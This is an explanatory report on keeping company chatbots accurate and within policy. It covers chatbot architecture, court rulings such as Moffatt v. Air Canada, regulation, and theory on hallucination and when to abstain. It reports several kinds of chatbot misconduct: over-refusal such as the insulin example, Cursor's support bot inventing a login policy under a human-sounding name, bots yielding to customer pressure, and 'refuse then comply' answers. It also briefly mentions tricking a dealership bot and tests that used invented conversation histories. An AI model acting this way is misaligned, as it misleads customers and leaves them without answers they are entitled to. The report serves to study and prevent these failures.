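# Keeping Company Chatbots Accurate and Within Policy

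## How company chatbots work and how their answers fail

A company chatbot is a program that answers customers or staff in ordinary language on behalf of the organisation that runs it. Banks, shops, airlines and government departments use them for questions about orders, refunds, fraud, tax and benefits. Current chatbots rely on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Three parties shape the answers: the developer (e.g. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), which trains the model; the operator, which deploys the chatbot and sets its rules; and the user, who talks to it.

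Older customer-service chatbots were chains of separate components. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) describes how the first component sorted a message under a label such as "Billing Issue" or "Order Status" and picked out the relevant details, and later components managed the dialogue and worded the reply. A mistake at the first step carried through to the last. But where staff had written the replies as templates, the operator knew every sentence the chatbot could send. A language model writes a new reply each time, and the customer is normally the first person to read it.

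### One question, step by step

A customer of Calder Air, an invented airline, types, "You cancelled my flight on Friday. Can I have the money back instead of a voucher?"

The operator of a company chatbot writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a chatbot at the British bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. The prompt has separate parts for the chatbot's role, its manner (respectful and factual), the order of its questions, and a list of "Don'ts".

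The customer's message first goes through an input check. The British Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official record from October 2025, describes this check for GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions using government guidance. Software searches each question for patterns that look like phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. NatWest combines a ready-made Amazon filter against harmful and manipulative content with its own blocks, for example on questions about the bank's internal processes.

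Next, the chatbot classifies the request, a step called routing. In GOV.UK Chat, a language model separates greetings, requests for advice and questions about guidance, and chooses how to respond to each. Calder Air's customer needs two sources, because the refund terms are in a document and the booking status is in a database. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes an architecture for such cases, with a routing layer that can send a question to the documents, the database or both. If the search finds two bookings under one name, the chatbot should ask which one the customer means, or abstain, rather than pick one arbitrarily.

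For the refund terms, the usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to the question and the model answers from them. GOV.UK Chat searches roughly 700,000 passages from about 100,000 pages, then gives the model the passages it retrieves, along with instructions and the question. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) adds that the engineers tell the model to rely only on GOV.UK guidance, and that the chatbot gives a partial answer where the guidance does not cover the whole question.

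The system then runs a second check, this time on the draft answer. Checks on users' messages or on draft answers are called guardrails. In GOV.UK Chat, another language model checks the draft for advice the service should not give and for unsuitable language or tone, and the user sees only answers that pass. Some conversations should go to a person instead. At NatWest, a separate model checks for customers who want to stop or who show signs of vulnerability, and directs them to other channels, such as a specialist team's phone line. Finally, the system logs the exchange. GOV.UK Chat keeps questions, answers and details of individual model responses for 12 months. *ShopEase* (2026), a research design for an online shop, has much the same parts, plus a stage called reflection.

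The operator controls the prompt, the documents, the routing, the checks, the handoff and the log, but not the model. The Government Digital Service runs Anthropic's Claude without training it and watches for updates that might change the results. NatWest also uses other companies' models and steers them through prompts alone. The developer decides how the model behaves by default and when a new version replaces the old one. The user decides how to word the question, how hard to press, and whether to follow the links GOV.UK Chat supplies for checking its answers.

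### Inaccurate, noncompliant and off-policy answers

An answer is inaccurate if it states something false about the world or about the operator's products and terms. It is noncompliant if it breaks a law or regulation that binds the operator. It is off-policy if it breaks the operator's own written rules on what the chatbot must, may and must not say or do. Refusing something the rules allow is also off-policy. One bad answer can be all three, but they are separate properties, as four answers from Calder Air's chatbot show.

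| Answer | Accurate? | Lawful? | Within the airline's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms to a man that his wife has a seat on the 9.40 to Porto | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mentions that a rival airline's fare on the same route is lower | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives the lounge's opening time as 5.00, when it is 6.00 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Declines to explain whether insulin may travel in the cabin | Nothing false | Yes | No |

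The answer about the wife's seat would be accurate but could still break the law. Suppose data-protection law forbids the airline to reveal a passenger's travel plans to others without her consent, and Calder Air's rules require an identity check before a change to a booking but do not mention questions about one. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases from tests on simulated companies. One chatbot opened an itinerary before verifying the customer's identity. Another went ahead with a refund at a spouse's request, although the rules required a check on the passenger and a transfer to staff. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) notes that technically correct advice on clinical research platforms can also breach regulatory limits.

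Calder Air does not want its chatbot to mention cheaper competitors, though no law forbids it. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the car maker in its test set the same kind of rule. People can check such rules only if they are definite. The *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) gives each invented company 8 to 10 allowed and 8 to 10 prohibited behaviours. Its drafting instructions ban words such as "appropriate" so that anyone reading a conversation can tell at once whether the chatbot followed the rule.

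The wrong opening time for the lounge is simply a factual error, on a subject that the airline's rules never mention. A false statement about refunds would be more serious, as Air Canada found in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. If an operator writes "be accurate" into its rules, every such error is also a policy violation, and the operator has to record the two separately to know which problem it has. Omissions are harder to classify. Zhou counts an answer as a factual error if it leaves out something a competent expert would think necessary, while the Government Digital Service scores factual completeness separately from factual accuracy. An answer that promises a refund but omits the deadline is arguably inaccurate, since the customer comes away believing something false. Other omissions are failures only if the operator's rules require the missing fact.

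The insulin case is an example of over-refusal. The model has presumably matched the word "insulin" to a rule against medical advice, although the airline's rules allow it to explain what passengers may carry. The refusal leaves the passenger without an answer before a flight, even though it may look cautious. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, likewise says that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'".

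*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) applies this view by scoring chatbots on the harmonic mean, 2AR/(A + R), of the share of in-scope questions they accept (A) and the share of out-of-scope questions they refuse (R). A chatbot that refuses everything scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

Liu and colleagues work at the level of the single answer. They break each rule into a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the answer it governs) and an effect (e.g. permit, prohibit, or require a check first). For each test question they then fix a set of things the answer must include, R, and a set it must avoid, F. If H is what the answer in fact contains, the answer fails when

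R ⊄ H or F ∩ H ≠ ∅,

that is, when anything required is missing or anything forbidden appears. Suppose that a man asks Calder Air in one message whether his own refund and his wife's have gone through. The chatbot must tell him about his own and withhold hers, so a full answer fails and so does a blanket refusal.

### Why general safety training does not cover this

Developers train models to refuse requests that would be harmful almost anywhere, such as requests for help with violence. Choi and colleagues call this universal safety and contrast it with alignment to one organisation's policy. Lei and colleagues similarly distinguish generic safety from operational safety, the ability to accept or refuse questions correctly for a specific purpose. Most of the answers that worry an operator are harmless in the ordinary sense. For example, a general assistant should compare air fares when a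 user asks, but Calder Air's chatbot should not. The airline has to supply this rule in its system prompt, because developers cannot train a model on rules that a company has not yet written.

A developer can train a model to follow operators' instructions in general. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect reasonable product decisions by an operator without asking for a justification. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes levels of authority, with a small set of hard rules that neither operators nor users can override and a larger set of defaults that they can. Because this training is general, the model receives each operator's specific rules through the prompt, and compliance depends on how reliably it gives that prompt due weight.

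Choi and colleagues found that 2025 models answered permitted questions well but enforced prohibitions badly, and they infer that general safety training fails to transfer to company rules. This inference goes somewhat beyond their experiment, which compared finished models and did not vary their safety training. Lei and colleagues treat an answer to a harmless but forbidden question as a warning of costly failures like Air Canada's. That is doubtful, because Air Canada's chatbot gave a false answer to a question it was meant to handle. Testing whether it would answer forbidden quiz questions might well have missed the problem.

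### Causes and symptoms

The three kinds of failure describe what is wrong with an answer but not what caused it. For example, if Calder Air's chatbot tells customers they have 30 days to claim a refund when the limit is 14, at least five different faults could have caused the error.

The airline may have shortened the limit in March and left the old page in the chatbot's document store, or it may never have put the limit in writing. An answer based on the old page can be grounded, meaning that the supplied documents support every claim in it, and still be false. This is why the Government Digital Service scores groundedness and factual accuracy separately. The search may also have returned the page for flexible fares even though the right page was in the store. The operator's instructions may conflict, with one telling the model to quote the fare conditions and another, left over from a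 winter of strikes, telling it to offer everyone 30 days. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, warns that engineers often blame such conflicts on an unreliable model. Even with the right page and clear instructions, the model may have hallucinated the number, meaning that it produced a plausible statement without support. Or the model may have agreed with a customer who insisted that an agent had already promised 30 days. NatWest's testers tried a version of this on their own system by feeding it invented conversation histories, and the bank changed its guardrails in response.

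Each cause needs a different fix. A better model would help with hallucination and perhaps with user pressure, but it would still quote an outdated page. Causes can also appear without any change to the operator's code. Zhou lists new model versions, prompt edits and document changes as reasons why a system that once passed its tests may later fail them. To tell the causes apart afterwards, an operator needs a log of the conversation, the passages that the search returned, and the versions of the prompt and model in use at the time.

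The symptoms of a failure can also mislead. Choi and colleagues read through failures on disguised requests that the chatbot should have refused. They found that 61–65% of those from proprietary models began with a refusal and then supplied the forbidden content. A monitor that only searches for a refusal would count these answers as successes.

### Counting answers or conversations

A failure rate also depends on whether one counts answers or conversations. If Calder Air's chatbot has 100 conversations with five answers each, and 50 of the 500 answers are bad, the rate per answer is 10%. The share of conversations with at least one bad answer is 50% if the bad answers fall in 50 different conversations, but 10% if they fill ten conversations. If every answer has the same independent 10% chance of failing, the expected share is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real failures probably cluster to some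 degree, since one outdated page can spoil several answers in a row and a model's earlier mistakes stay in its input for each new turn.

The share of responses that are wrong and the share of conversations that contain a wrong response can't be calculated from each other without knowing how long conversations run and how failures cluster. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports the government's figure of 90% accuracy for GOV.UK Chat in tests. That figure describes responses, so we can't use it alone to work out how many users received at least one wrong answer. The share of conversations with a failure also depends on how the operator defines a conversation. Under the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, the service groups a user's interactions into a history that can continue over several sessions, and a longer history is more likely to contain a failure.

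An engineer looking for a faulty page needs to see individual answers, and Liu and colleagues used question–answer pairs when they audited live chatbots. A manager who wants to know how many customers the chatbot misled needs to count conversations. Some failures also show up only in the whole exchange. NatWest's chatbot is meant to send each case to the right team, so Atreya and colleagues score the classification it reaches after the full dialogue. The chatbot could ask a fraud victim sensible questions and state nothing false, yet still send them to the team for disputed payments.

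## Court rulings, regulators and public incidents

The public knows about company chatbot failures mostly from a few answers that led to lawsuits or news stories. One of the best known concerned an airline refund of less than C$1,000.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form, according to a screenshot quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked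 to another page of the airline's site, where the policy excluded requests made after travel.

Moffatt booked the outward flight for C$794.98 and, five days later, the return for C$845.38. An employee said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed late applications. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay.

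The airline argued before the tribunal that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that terms in its tariff protected it, and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It never produced the tariff. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect claiming the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Commentators often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada itself. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

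The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The duty followed from the commercial relationship. Reliance was reasonable because Moffatt had no way of knowing that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The reasoning on negligence is thinner. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, and noted that the airline could not explain why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot or why customers should check one against the other. That mostly explains why Moffatt could trust the answer, but the decision does not set out what a careful airline would have done, such as how often to test a chatbot or compare it with the policy page. In a post to a legal mailing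 list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley called the problem "only rather superficially analyzed".

The cause of the error is also unknown, since Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt's conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may well have been a pre-written reply that no longer matched the policy. Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as a step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools, but nothing in the decision shows that this tool was any different. An executive quoted in *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) goes further and lists the case among chatbot hallucinations. The case is weak evidence about language models, though its legal reasoning would apply equally to them.

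Rivers awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare with taxes and charges. This came to C$650.88, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (Two of the sums in the decision are each out by ten dollars. Its own figures give damages of C$670.88.)

The order binds Air Canada and Moffatt but not other courts, and once filed it has the force of a Provincial Court order. The tribunal's small-claims limit is C$5,000, according to Lerners, a Canadian law firm. It decided this case on written evidence, with Moffatt self-represented and an employee acting for the airline. An operator that produced its contract terms and testing records could argue a stronger defence. Lawyers elsewhere still find the reasoning persuasive. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*,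 think South African courts may well reason the same way, although no reported case there had tested the point by October 2026.

### A promise of compensation in Hangzhou

A Chinese court reached the opposite result. In 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. Sixth Tone reports that the chatbot described a nonexistent campus of a real university and later told him he would receive 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) for the mistake. It also advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000* reports that the chatbot acknowledged the error only after Liang produced official admissions documents. Liang followed the advice and sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

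The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a note by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, relies on the court's published account and dates the ruling to December 2025. Gowling WLG, another law firm, dates it to January 2026.

On the promise, the court reasoned that only people and organisations can make a binding declaration under Chinese law, so the chatbot could not make one itself. The court also found that the chatbot had not made one for the developer, because it was not the developer's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the developer had set it up to convey an offer to pay. Finally, the court found that Liang could not reasonably rely on such a statement because the output of these systems is so uncertain.

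Liang sought damages for the false answer. Under strict product liability, he would not have needed to prove that the developer was careless. The court held that generative AI is a service, not a product, partly because it lacks stable, inspectable measures of quality, and partly because strict liability would burden developers and slow innovation. Liang therefore had to show fault and actual harm.

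The standard of care depended on the type of content. Developers have strict duties to review harmful and illegal content. For content that is only inaccurate, they must take effective measures to improve accuracy but need not guarantee a correct answer. The court thought that current technology does not allow a developer to check every answer from a chatbot that takes questions on any subject. Developers must still warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong and use industry-standard safeguards. The court expects more in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

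The developer met this standard. It had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places in the interface. It had completed the national security filings for its model, and it gave evidence of several layers of guardrails. According to CTILS, the court also emphasised that Liang had suffered no actual harm.

Much of this reasoning would be less helpful to a company defending its chatbot. An airline's chatbot answers a limited range of questions, and the airline wrote the correct answers to many of them, so it can hardly say that checking is infeasible. An operator that loads its refund terms into a chatbot has also arguably set it up to convey those terms, which is the evidence missing in Liang's case. The point about reliance may still apply in extreme cases. The Markup's March 2024 article *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* mentions pranksters who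 tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling vehicles for a dollar. A court could refuse them the cars because nobody reasonably believes such a price, and still hold the dealer to a plausible statement about a warranty.

### German rulings in 2026

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm took a stricter view of a company's own chatbot. The defendant, Aesthetify, is a cosmetic-surgery business run by two doctors known on German social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick (DLA Piper, 2026). Its chatbot told users that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither holds. The regional consumer association sued under the law against unfair competition.

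Aesthetify denied responsibility for what the chatbot said. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the court held that the chatbot was part of the company's business organisation and that its statements were the company's own. The company would be liable even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. According to the judgment, published on the website of the claimant, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, Aesthetify's site never called the two directors specialists, but at some point it had advertised other doctors, some of them former employees, who did hold such titles. The model may have taken correct information about those doctors and applied it to the directors, but the court did not need to determine this.

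The company had switched the chatbot off but had not signed an undertaking to stop making the claims, so the court issued an order. The consumer association sought no damages and did not have to find a patient who had relied on the answer. This kind of action is therefore easier to bring than Moffatt's, and careful programming is no defence. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not yet final, with leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

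Courts also disagree about warnings. In June 2026, a German court ruling on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, rejected the argument that users could check the linked sources and knew that AI makes mistakes. According to Connor in Deutsche Welle, the judges considered the overview a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign of being unreliable. Google said it would appeal. A judge in the US state of Georgia, by contrast, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The ABA Journal notes that the journalist who received the answer had seen disclaimers, and that ChatGPT had at first replied that it could not open the document he asked about.

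Google and OpenAI were defending general tools that made statements about other people. An operator has a weaker argument that customers should have known better when its chatbot misstates the operator's own terms, and Rivers had already rejected the idea that customers should double-check one part of a website against another. Experiments with users can address the separate question of whether warnings change what customers do.

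### New York's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website. City of New York's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023) promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Five months later reporters at The Markup, an investigative news outlet, tested the chatbot with questions a business owner might ask. It answered that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that a restaurant could refuse cash, and that employers could take a cut of workers' tips. All three are illegal in the city, with a minor exception for vouchers in small buildings where the owner's family lives. The housing director of a legal aid organisation then ran her own tests, and the chatbot told her that landlords could lock tenants out.

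The answers also varied. One reporter got the correct reply about vouchers, but ten of the outlet's staff asked the same question and all got the wrong one. Others soon found more errors. In the Associated Press report *New York City's AI chatbot*, Offenhartz (2024) found the chatbot suggesting that an employer can legally fire a worker who complains about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant can legally serve cheese that a rat has bitten.

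The city has not published a technical explanation, but the most likely one is poor grounding. The chatbot was supposed to draw on official pages, yet it often answered without any links. Microsoft, whose AI service it ran on, told Offenhartz that it was working with the city to ground answers in official documents. Some of the errors are consistent with a model relying on what it had learned in training. No US federal law requires shops to take cash or landlords in general to take vouchers, so the chatbot's answers on those points would be right in many other places. Its answer about tips, however, would be wrong anywhere in the country. Without the city's logs, outsiders cannot rule out gaps in the 2,000 pages or a faulty search.

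The chatbot's page had a feedback form and the city said it reviewed questions, but the press brought the errors to public attention. At least one business owner had also noticed mistakes and told a restaurant association. Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and said the team would fix it. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes new text on the page that told visitors not to treat answers as legal or professional advice. The city had not made the chatbot's answers consistent with this text. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied that it could.

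Later the city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. The chatbot stayed online for almost two years after the first report. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save about half a million dollars. The Markup could not establish the running cost, but its *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended". City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone, although city agencies still use other AI tools. A probe of three other municipal chatbots, covered later with audits of live systems, tests whether such errors occur outside New York.

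### Cursor's invented login rule

MyCity's chatbot misstated laws that the city had published. In April 2025, the support bot for Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding tool, invented a rule. Users had found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between computers. When one wrote to customer support, the bot replied by email as "Sam" that this was intentional. According to eWeek, the email said Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription" for security reasons.

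Sam was a bot, and Anysphere had no such rule. A bug caused the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, quoting The Register, describes the bug as an apparent race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of several operations finishes first. It created unwanted sessions on slow connections. The bot presumably had no information about the bug, and a limit of one device per subscription is a plausible explanation because many software companies have one. The bot would have been accurate if it had said it did not know the cause or passed the question to an employee.

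The customer who received the email posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, where some other programmers said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that the email was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He apologised, and later said the company had refunded the customer and now labelled AI replies to support emails. The label tells customers that an AI wrote the reply, but it does not prevent the AI from inventing another policy. The company also fixed the bug.

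The false explanation did harm of its own, because customers who might have waited for a bug to be fixed had a reason to leave once they heard that the product was designed to work that way. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* similarly argues that an invented policy sent through a company's own support channel carries the same authority as a real one. The number of customers who left is unknown. Goldman refers to a wave of cancellations, but her evidence is users' own reports.

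### What regulators require

Courts mostly deal with a chatbot's answer after someone has complained about it. Regulators also impose duties in advance, though few of those duties were written for chatbots.

Under Regulation E, which covers electronic payments in the US, a bank that receives notice of an unauthorised transfer has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days in most cases if it provisionally credits the customer's account. The notice can be spoken or written. The official commentary lets a bank insist on a particular phone number or address, but only if it has reasonable procedures for directing customers there when they complain in some other way. A customer who types "I never made this payment" into a chat window is trying to give notice. If the chatbot replies with general tips on card safety, the bank may be in breach even if the tips are accurate.

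In the European Union, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Eckert summarises it as a duty to inform users transparently that they are communicating with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The duty falls on the system's provider, which can be the operator if it has a chatbot built and runs it under its own name. A support bot that signs its emails "Sam" and does not mention that it is a machine would now be hard to defend in Europe. The article covers disclosure, so a properly labelled chatbot can comply with it and still give wrong answers. Other laws apply to accuracy, including the unfair-competition rules applied in Hamm. Eckert adds that under data-protection law a company may also be responsible for false statements its chatbot makes about customers or employees.

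One of the rules that New York's chatbot got wrong is the US Federal Trade Commission's ban on funeral homes concealing their prices. The same rule requires funeral homes to give prices to people who ask by telephone. If a funeral home told its voice assistant never to discuss prices, so that families had to come in, an assistant that obeyed would put the home in violation whenever a caller asked for prices. Tests of whether the chatbot follows the operator's policy would not detect this, because the policy itself breaks the rule.

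China regulates accuracy more directly. The duty of effort that the Hangzhou court applied comes from Article 4(5) of the country's interim measures on generative AI.

### Why cases give no failure rate

A single documented case proves that a failure can happen, and the rulings show who may have to pay for it. Air Canada paid for its chatbot's error, while Liang recovered nothing. Neither result shows how often chatbots make errors, because nobody knows how many answers the operators' chatbots gave or how many errors went unnoticed.

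The number of public cases depends on how many answers a chatbot gives, what share are wrong, and how likely a wrong answer is to become public. Suppose one wrong answer in a thousand becomes public. A chatbot that gives a million answers, 0.1% of them wrong, will produce one public case on average. A chatbot that gives 20,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, will also produce one on average, although its error rate is 50 times as high.

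The chance that a chatbot's error becomes public varies a great deal. Cursor's customers are programmers who could discuss the problem on a public forum within hours. A New York landlord who turned away a tenant on the city chatbot's advice would have had no reason to complain, and the tenant might never have learned where the advice came from. The Markup acknowledged that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false answers. The city said in the chatbot's defence that it had given thousands of people accurate answers, but did not say how many answers were inaccurate. Lawsuits are an even more selective sample of errors, since few customers will spend more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars.

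Public incident databases inherit these gaps. *Incident 1039*, the AI Incident Database's entry on Cursor, describes the invented policy and the reported cancellations, but its summary does not give the number of emails Sam sent or the share that were wrong. Anysphere could work out both from its own records if it checked a random sample of the replies, including those that nobody complained about.

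## What theory says about wrong answers and when to withhold one

Learning theory helps explain why language models make up answers, as Cursor's support bot did, instead of replying "I don't know." An operator can decide when to withhold an answer by comparing the harm a wrong answer would do with the harm of giving none.

### Why models make up facts

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then adjust its behaviour (post-training). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains no errors, and that post-training fails to remove them because of how developers grade models.

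Their proof links two tasks: generating a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. A language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to every text. It counts a statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives the result as

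err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's own output is above the cut-off and how often real text is.

A model can misjudge statements in two ways. It may give a false statement a probability above the cut-off, in which case it will generate that statement at least that often. Or it may give valid statements too little probability. If errors far outnumber valid statements, most of the missing probability goes to errors.

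Birthdays are an example, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about someone gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as false, which is wrong for half the test. This makes err_iiv 0.5, and δ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the error rate of random guessing.

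For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound also subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the simple version holds only for very large datasets. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next one would be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that did not allow "I don't know" as an answer.

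### With the right document in the prompt

The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors and that users' questions resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic, though they expect more errors when either assumption fails. The bound is informative only if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training can undo this. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards.

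Companies deploy models that have been through post-training, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for their chatbots. It does suggest which questions are risky to answer without documents. Calder Air's 14-day refund limit may appear on a single web page, or the airline may have set it after the model's training ended. A model answering from memory may well give a more common figure, such as 30 days.

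If the right page is in the prompt, the model only has to read the limit, and the argument about rare facts no longer applies. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model trained to guess will still guess when a search finds nothing useful. Models can also misread text in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and answered 2 or 3 every time.

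### How grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made more than three times as many errors.

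Kalai and colleagues infer that developers who optimise for accuracy end up with models that guess. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training two otherwise identical models under different grading. Their narrower experiment had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 under grading that deducted a point for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a safeguard that works. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, describes how training on human ratings also encourages guessing by rewarding confident answers whether or not they are right.

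Operators can also create this incentive. If Calder Air judges its chatbot by the share of conversations that end without a handoff, every wrong answer that a customer believes counts as a success.

### When a handoff is cheaper

Let W be the cost of a wrong answer, H the cost of a handoff and p the chance that the answer is wrong. Answering costs pW on average and a handoff costs H, so the chatbot should answer only when

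pW < H, or p < H/W.

Suppose a wrong answer about refunds costs Calder Air €800 in compensation and lost business, and a handoff costs €8 in agent time. A handoff is then cheaper on average when the chance of error is above 8/800, or 1%. An answer with a 0.5% chance of error costs €4 on average, so it is worth giving. One with a 3% chance costs €24, three times as much as a handoff.

This assumes that agents never make mistakes. If an agent is wrong with probability q, the handoff costs H + qW and the limit rises to H/W + q. With agents who are wrong 2% of the time, the chatbot should answer whenever its own risk is below 3%. The limit also depends on the subject. If giving the wrong opening time for the lounge costs €20, the chatbot can answer with up to a 40% chance of error.

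The rule can also serve as a marking scheme. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. A model with probability c of being right gains by answering when c − (1 − c)L > 0, which means c > L/(1 + L). To set the threshold at t, the examiner therefore uses a penalty of

L = t/(1 − t).

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2.) Calder Air's threshold for refunds is 0.99, so its penalty is 99, which matches its costs in euros. Compared with a handoff, a right answer saves €8 and a wrong one loses €792, 99 times as much.

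Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero, which is worse than refusing every question. Newer models have since replaced all four, and SimpleQA asks about more obscure facts than most customers do. Still, an operator should not assume that a model will abstain when it should just because the prompt states the penalty for errors.

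### Estimating the chance of error

The cost rule needs a value for p. A chatbot's confidence is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 99% confidence, 99% are right. This kind of calibration differs from δ, which concerns how likely the model is to produce each text. A model that never made a false statement would have a large δ, but its confidence in its answers could still be perfectly calibrated.

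Calibration alone is not enough either. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer is calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which answers are wrong. Under the 1% rule, it would hand off every question.

One common way to measure confidence is to have the system generate several answers to the same question and count how many match. This can catch made-up details, which tend to vary from one attempt to the next. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that it misses consistent errors. If Calder Air's document store holds an old page, all the answers may agree on the outdated figure of 30 days. A later section covers how accurate such detectors are in practice.

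### Choosing a threshold from labelled questions

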